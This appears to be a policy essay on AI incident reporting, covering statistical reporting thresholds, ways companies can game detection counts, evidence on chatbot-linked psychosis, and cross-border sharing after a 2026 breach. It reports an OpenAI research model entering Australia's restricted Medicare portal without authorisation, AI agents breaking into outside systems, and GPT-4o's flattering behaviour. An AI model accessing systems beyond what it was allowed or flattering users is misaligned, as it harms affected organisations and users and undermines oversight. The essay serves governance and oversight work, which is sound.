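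The tolerance has to suit the size of the company. A chatbot with 100,000 users would average ten cases a week, and chance alone would push the count above 12 in about one week in five. A small company should therefore report over a longer period, perhaps a quarter.

A trigger of this kind fails if the baseline is already harmful. Suppose a rival chatbot encourages delusions in 1,000 users per million from its first day. With the same tolerance, its limit is 1,200, so its maker could stay at 1,100 for years without filing a report, while the company in the table has to report at 122. Companies would also have a reason to launch a bad product before the regulator set the baseline. The simplest remedy is to add a ceiling for all companies, say 200 per million. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable.

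A moving baseline is also dangerous. If the regulator compared each week only with the week before, the rate could rise by 1 per cent a week, from 100 to 168 in a year, without ever triggering a report. Gomez and colleagues would also make sustained increases reportable, which would catch this. A baseline that can fall as products improve but never rise would catch it too.

The company can also avoid setting off the trigger by choosing how it counts cases. Suppose that in week 4 it adjusts its detection software, which then misses a fifth of the cases it used to find. The reported rate drops from 122 to 98, although nothing has changed for users.

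This needn't involve bad faith. Software that catches more of the dangerous conversations usually also flags more harmless ones, so engineers have to trade one off against the other. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. Clinicians reviewing the model's replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A regulator could require a company to run the old and new software on the same conversations for a month and publish both results. Outside auditors could also test each version on a fixed set of conversations that the company had never seen.

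Figures from different companies are not yet comparable either. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude, which found "severe disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000 and reported that this had become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The term roughly means a risk that the AI distorts what a user believes or does, and it only partly overlaps with OpenAI's categories. Gomez and colleagues want agreed definitions first, then continuous monitoring in place of occasional research papers, and only then tolerances. This order makes sense but could easily take years. A regulator could start sooner by fixing one narrow measure for each large company and comparing the company's results only with its own earlier ones.

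### Why reports can rise when the danger has not

Companies cannot detect every diffuse harm from their own data. The developer of a hiring program may never learn which rejections were unfair. Sidhu and colleagues note that some incidents can be detected only if the people affected report them.

Statistical methods can reveal patterns in such reports even when no single report proves anything. *From individual experience to collective evidence*, a 2025 paper by Dai, Gradu and colleagues cited by Gomez and colleagues, proposes this approach. One simple method is to look for a group that complains more often than its size would predict. Suppose a regulator receives 200 complaints about a hiring program. If people over 55 make up 10 per cent of applicants, about 20 of the complaints should come from them. If 38 do, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

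The gap is a good reason to investigate the program but doesn't prove that it discriminates. Older applicants may complain more readily, or a newspaper may have just run a story about ageism in hiring. The 38 complaints also mean little unless the company discloses the ages of all its applicants to the regulator. If the regulator repeats the test every week, it needs a strict standard, because a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm would produce two or three false alarms a year. Some victims will never complain, including those who don't know that a fake image of them exists and those who are convinced that the chatbot is right.

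*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why the number of reported incidents might rise. Each use of the technology may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may be paying more attention. Reporting delays also make the count less reliable. In the paper's data on driverless cars, incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened.

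Abraham and colleagues used driverless cars to test how well press reports track real events. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days, and the study compared those reports with the incidents in the AIID. The AIID recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant match. Part of the mismatch probably arises because the AIID also includes incidents involving Teslas supervised by a human, but the result is still poor for anyone who hopes to use the AIID to follow trends.

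Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the AIID stayed roughly flat while the cars drove much further. Incidents per million miles therefore seemed to fall, but there were so few incidents that the fall could easily be due to chance.

### Tracking AI harm like a disease

Abraham and colleagues propose treating incident counts as public health bodies treat early figures on an outbreak. Those bodies rarely know the true number of infections, but they can often tell whether a disease is spreading or has settled at a steady level. The proposal sorts each type of AI harm into one of six phases:

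1. no evidence that it has occurred
2. rare
3. expanding rapidly, without effective controls
4. endemic, meaning persistently common, without effective controls
5. endemic, but with controls that reduce it
6. rare because controls are working

"Endemic" is a useful word here because it describes a standing condition without requiring anyone to say when it began. A government could also set a response for each phase, such as simple monitoring for a rare harm and audits for one that is expanding.

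Software could not assign the phases reliably. When Abraham and colleagues applied the same rules to the AIID data and to California's collision reports, the two results agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. They conclude that experts should assign the phases, using the statistics as one source among several. Their demonstration of this is weak because they already knew the history of driverless cars when they identified its important moments from the AIID's records.

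Their second case, deepfakes, has no official count to compare with. They adjusted the count of 296 incidents for press attention, measured by Google searches for the word, and for the availability of the tools. The adjusted level jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. The measure of availability is crude because it counts the stars that users gave eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub. Stars show that people liked a program, but not whether each user made one image with it or 10,000.

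The comparison with disease also has a limit that Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. Regulators could respond to a fatal driverless-car crash because a few companies ran the fleets, but nobody can recall a deepfake program that thousands of anonymous people have already copied.

### Showing that AI caused the harm

Investigators can sometimes use logs to trace a break-in to one company's AI agents. Logs alone can't show that a chatbot made psychosis more common in a population, because that requires evidence of how common it would have been without the chatbot.

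Medical records are one starting point for finding these harms. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a study by Bergson and colleagues of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers classified 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64 per cent of those cases and rarely set off new ones.

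Counting every patient whose notes matched a keyword would have more than doubled the study's total. According to an earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", and three people then read the notes. The notes of 73 patients with psychosis mentioned AI. Of these patients, 17 had used it with no apparent ill effect, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot.

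Bergson and colleagues also found that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, its notably flattering model, in May 2024. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, because the period after the release made up about 23 of the study's 40 months, and a constant rate would have produced about 16 cases in that time. Growing chatbot use and doctors' new awareness of the problem could also have raised the number.

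The Vanderbilt figure may well be too low. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports on a similar study of medical records by Østergaard, who says that such records show only "the tip of the iceberg" because doctors don't routinely ask patients about chatbots. But the patients might also have become worse without a chatbot. The Vanderbilt figure and OpenAI's 0.07 per cent don't contradict each other, because the hospital counted patients whose doctors had noted a link, while the company counted users with possible symptoms, whatever the cause.

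People who are becoming ill may turn to a chatbot because of their illness, so better evidence would show whether heavy use came before or after the symptoms. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could establish the order of events. The study would be more persuasive if it also included similar patients who did not use chatbots.

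The most convincing evidence would come from AI companies. They can release a new model to a random selection of users first, so the two groups should differ only in the model they use. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group needed emergency psychiatric care. If, for example, ten in every 100,000 users need such care in a month with the old model and 12 with the new one, researchers would need more than four million users in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No hospital has that many patients, but the largest AI companies have far more users.

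It would be wrong to give people a model the company believed was dangerous, so researchers would have to use releases going ahead anyway. They would also need to link accounts to medical records, which many users would refuse. If too few agreed, researchers might have to measure something more common than emergencies, such as poor sleep or missed work.

Even a perfect result would apply only to the group. If the rate rose from 10 to 12, the new model would account for two of every 12 cases, but nobody could tell which two. This would make the harm difficult to handle in court or to report on a form with a field for the victim. A register modelled on emissions reporting could easily record it as an estimated number of extra cases, with a range of uncertainty.

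## Sharing reports between countries with different laws

A company can train a model in California, and an agent running on it can break into a computer in Canberra. Most chemical accidents stay within one country, so an international AI database would depend more than eMARS does on reports from other countries. It would also need reports from governments that have no law or court in common.

"Sharing reports" can mean three quite different things:

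| Kind of sharing | Chemical example | Purpose | Why governments do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reports | France reports a refinery fire to eMARS | Learning | EU law requires it |
| Voluntary contributions | A country outside the EU adds an accident to eMARS | Learning | They choose to |
| Urgent notice | A country warns its neighbour that a toxic spill is coming down the river | Limiting harm that is still happening | A treaty requires it, or the neighbours cooperate |

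Under the industrial accidents convention of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a member country must warn others without delay if a chemical accident on its territory could affect them. eMARS is far too slow for such warnings, and a similar database for AI incidents would be too slow to help a government when an AI agent had got into its computers.

### What volunteers add to eMARS

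EU members must report major accidents to eMARS. According to the European Commission, OECD countries outside the EU and UNECE countries under the convention may also report. Their officials enter the reports directly, as officials in EU countries do.

The Commission gives no figure for how many reports these volunteers send, and the database's categories make it hard to work one out. An accident in a non-EU OECD country may appear under "other events", which are usually transport accidents. Sites outside the EU have no Seveso classification, but many EU sites in the older reports also lack one, so a missing classification does not show that a site is outside the EU.

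Governments outside the EU probably send few reports to eMARS. Even EU governments, which already have the staff and accounts to report, submit few near misses when reporting them is optional, and a government outside the EU has even less reason to report. eMARS is therefore a good precedent for letting outsiders contribute to a database that is compulsory for its members, but weak evidence that they would contribute much.

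Some organisations have also begun reporting voluntarily on how they manage AI risk. dig.watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that by February 2026, 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted such reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, a code of conduct that the G7 countries launched. A company can write one without admitting that anything has gone wrong, so the number of reports is weak evidence of how many companies would report a break-in.

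### The Medicare breach

Urgent notice went badly in a 2026 case in which OpenAI notified Services Australia months after an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal. The portal is for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) cites the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, for the date of entry, 18 June. OpenAI was training and evaluating the model internally, without the safeguards it applies to public products. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' or clients' records.

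OpenAI discovered the breach in August. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company told Australia in September through a general email address. The message reached Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the model got in. Albanese made the breach public on 23 September at the United Nations General Assembly.

The company apologised five days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. It also promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.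 Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Albanese said the company had been very constructive and open since the breach came to light, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

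The 84 days consist of two delays with different remedies. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited about a month after discovering the breach to give notice, which would mean that discovery took nearly eight weeks. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the total by about four weeks. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened the longer delay before discovery.

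The general email address is the easiest part to fix. Each government could name one office to receive such notices at any hour, and most countries already have a national computer emergency team that could take on this role. Governments would also need to handle the notices quickly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports delays in Canberra as well, citing emails and texts.

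A useful notice could have been very short. Services Australia needed to know which of its systems the model had entered and when, which network addresses the traffic came from, and whether OpenAI had stopped it. With those facts, it could have searched its own logs before they expired instead of relying on OpenAI's assurance about patient records. It did not need to know why the model had done it, which presumably took OpenAI's investigators most of the month.

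No reporting law in the EU or the American states requires a developer to notify a foreign government. The breach injured nobody, so it would also have been hard to fit into California's definition of a critical safety incident. Once OpenAI knew about the breach, it could choose when and through what channel to give notice.

### What Australia decided

On 10 November Albanese released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach, and his government accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes Recommendation 3, under which the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date, though some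 accounts treat it as a decision to make incident reporting mandatory.

The government made a firmer promise in a separate announcement the same day. It plans legislation that would require developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to report incidents rapidly if they operate in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. The developers would also have their models independently evaluated and have to meet security requirements during development. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) adds that a new regulator would enforce the rules. Bot Mutiny reports that the review called for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which could make a company criminally liable for not stopping its agents.

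This is a practical way to bind a foreign company without a treaty, because OpenAI wants Australian customers. It has two weaknesses. A developer with no business in Australia could release an agent onto Australian computers and have no obligation to the regulator. And a notice to the Australian government would not reach New Zealand or Kenya unless Australia passed it on.

Australia has not set a good example on that last point, since it published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Many governments run similar portals and might have learned from an account of how the model got in and why nobody noticed. There may be sound security reasons for withholding parts of that account. Still, the site's name is public while what went wrong there is not, which is the reverse of how eMARS works.

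### What governments have agreed

By December 2026 governments had agreed to share reports of serious AI incidents, but not what to share, with whom or by when.

| Date in 2026 | Who | On sharing incidents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Governments should strengthen transparency, including shared reporting of serious incidents | Joint call, with no procedure |
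| 28 October | Singapore | A voluntary pilot covering failures and near misses | Proposed |
| 28 October | Finland and Norway | Expert talks among interested countries on AI safety and security | Announced, with no timetable |
| 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | A commitment to information sharing and early warning; a promise to explore a mechanism | Signed as a diplomatic statement |

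The September text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories want governments to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Albanese signed it eleven days after OpenAI's email reached Services Australia and two days before he told the public about the breach. The published list of signatories includes Germany, Canada, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

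Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete proposal, at a virtual meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he said that almost everything known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses using the models also see serious failures and near misses. Existing laws may not require anyone to report these cases. Under his proposal, interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share. The OECD's common format is an obvious starting point for this. The countries would then explore ways to exchange reports securely, and find out what works before considering a wider framework.

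EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that participation would be voluntary and that Wong wants the exchange to respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. In a statement after the meeting, Finland and Norway said that experts from interested countries would go on to discuss how to improve AI safety and security, but they did not say whether anyone had accepted the pilot.

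The November text appears to go furthest, but its details are much weaker than its general commitment. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says that policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". However, the signatories only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including warning signs. They will explore whether a mechanism for doing this would help and what it might cover. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the initiative lacks teeth. That seems fair on incident sharing, because signatories could break the promise to explore a mechanism only by refusing to discuss one.

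The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, the best-known victim of an OpenAI incident, but not the US government. Google and Meta did not sign, though both have disclosed that their models broke into outside systems. The only governments that signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Singapore and Australia, which have the most developed plans, signed only the call.

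The European Commission would like a broader agreement that includes the United States. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Financial Times report that the EU has so far failed to persuade President Trump and hopes for more from Congress, where the Democrats won both chambers in November. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, expects an agreement to take time. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and three European civil society groups have asked EU leaders to support it.

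### Do the EU's conditions hold among rivals?

Required reporting to eMARS works partly because EU members have a common court and similar regulators, and because the reports have little military value. Countries that compete over AI have no common court, and most do not have similar regulators. The military value of AI incident reports is also a problem, but it is easier to manage than it first appears.

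None of the 2026 documents creates a court, or even a formal way to complain about a government that withholds reports. Rival countries still sometimes accept a duty to notify each other of accidents. In 1986, months after Chernobyl, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that requires countries to tell others about nuclear accidents that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The convention left the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

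The precedent is encouraging, but large nuclear accidents were already nearly impossible to hide. Swedish instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident. A government that might be caught has a reason to report even if no court can punish it. AI break-ins are much easier to hide. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, and might never have found out if the company had said nothing. Better detection by victims would therefore create some of the pressure to report that the EU's court provides for eMARS.

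Similar regulators matter because someone in each country has to collect the facts and someone abroad has to understand them. Seveso requires every member state to have a competent authority with similar powers. For AI, the best comparison of national arrangements is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, one of which covers incident reporting and the sharing of near misses. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries, or seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for this. The report also found particularly clear gaps in exchanging information about risks across borders and in learning from incidents.

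The assessment relied on public information up to 31 August 2026, so it would have missed confidential arrangements and everything Australia announced later. It also depends on a judgement about what counts as "relatively stable". But even if the true figure were twice as high, around ten of the 24 countries would have no settled system to send reports from. In the United States, no federal law clearly requires companies to report an AI breakout, so a foreign regulator looking for its American counterpart might have to contact California's emergency services.

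Having different regulators also makes it harder to decide who should write the report. In eMARS, the country where the event occurred writes it, but the Medicare breach occurred in two countries. Australian officials could describe what the model did on their portal, but they have little access to OpenAI's logs and staff. American officials could obtain the logs but have no clear duty to do so. If only Australia filed a report, the section on causes would be nearly blank. A shared database would need joint reports for such cases, in which each government completes the parts it has evidence for.

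The military objection is that AI incident reports are worth stealing, whereas a foreign army has little use for an account of a chlorine leak. A rival would learn from a full account of the Hugging Face attack how well American models can hack, how hundreds of agents coordinated and which flaw they used. No government will share that information with a competitor while the flaw is still unpatched.

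Yet OpenAI published a long technical report on that attack, and any intelligence service could read it. So much can be made public once the flaw has been repaired, and the remaining secrets are a small part of most reports. Governments could divide the material as they would for published lessons, sharing what others need to check their own systems. They could also withhold detailed measurements of a model's capabilities from rivals.

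Rival countries have a reason for urgent notice that EU members mostly lack. If an American company's AI agent accidentally entered a Chinese ministry's network during a test, China could reasonably mistake this for espionage. A prompt explanation might prevent retaliation. But a spy caught in the same network would offer the same explanation, so the notice would need supporting evidence, such as logs showing what the agent had been told to do.

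Experts already work together across this divide. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who chairs the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act, co-leads the World Internet Conference's AI safety programme with Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing. This falls far short of two governments exchanging confidential reports, but if those governments ever want a common list of incident categories, experts with these ties could draft one that both sides would read.

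### A pilot or a binding duty?

The main argument for starting with a voluntary pilot is that it could begin soon. A treaty would take years and would need a definition of a reportable incident, which lawyers cannot agree on even within the EU. A handful of countries could try a short reporting form next spring, find out which questions officials interpret differently, and revise those questions by the summer. Wong's focus on users is also sensible, because a hospital or ministry that reports strange behavior in another company's model has less to lose than the developer and will see failures that never appear in the developer's logs.

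However, volunteers tend to send whatever is least burdensome for them to share. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack and had strong reasons to look responsible, yet it took a month to write to Australia. Google disclosed its model's break-ins only when a newspaper asked. A pilot without the United States or China would also lack the governments with power over most of the leading developers. It could collect plenty of minor reports from users and very few explanations. Worse, ministers could use the pilot as an argument against passing a law.

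Those who want a binding duty can therefore argue that companies and governments would prefer not to send the most important reports, and that only a deadline and a penalty will change that. Australia's plan suggests that several countries could create such a duty without a treaty if each made notification a condition of doing business. A developer that wanted to sell in all of them would have to build one system that could notify any of them.

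The best reply is that governments would probably have bound companies to the wrong definition of an incident. Most of the legal definitions written before the summer of 2026 require injury or serious damage. A treaty that used them would not have covered the Medicare breach, and amending a treaty takes far longer than changing the reporting form in a pilot program. A legal duty to report also doesn't guarantee a useful report. The AI Office was dissatisfied with what OpenAI sent it about the Hugging Face attack. If the governments that mattered most refused to join, a binding treaty would mostly bind countries that would have taken part voluntarily.

 

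But the two arguments largely concern different kinds of sharing. Urgent notice suits a binding duty because it needs only a few facts and has a simple trigger, an agent entering somebody else's computer. Countries can impose that duty now through national law, one market at a time. Reports meant for learning need agreed categories and a lot of trust, and a pilot is a sensible way to develop both.

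The pilot would need a test of whether it was working, and nobody has proposed one so far. After a year, its organisers could list every serious AI incident that had become public in the participating countries and count how many had been reported to the pilot first. Governments could reasonably leave the pilot voluntary if the count was eight out of ten. If it was only two, they would have much better evidence for a binding duty to report than they have today, and a tested form to use for it.
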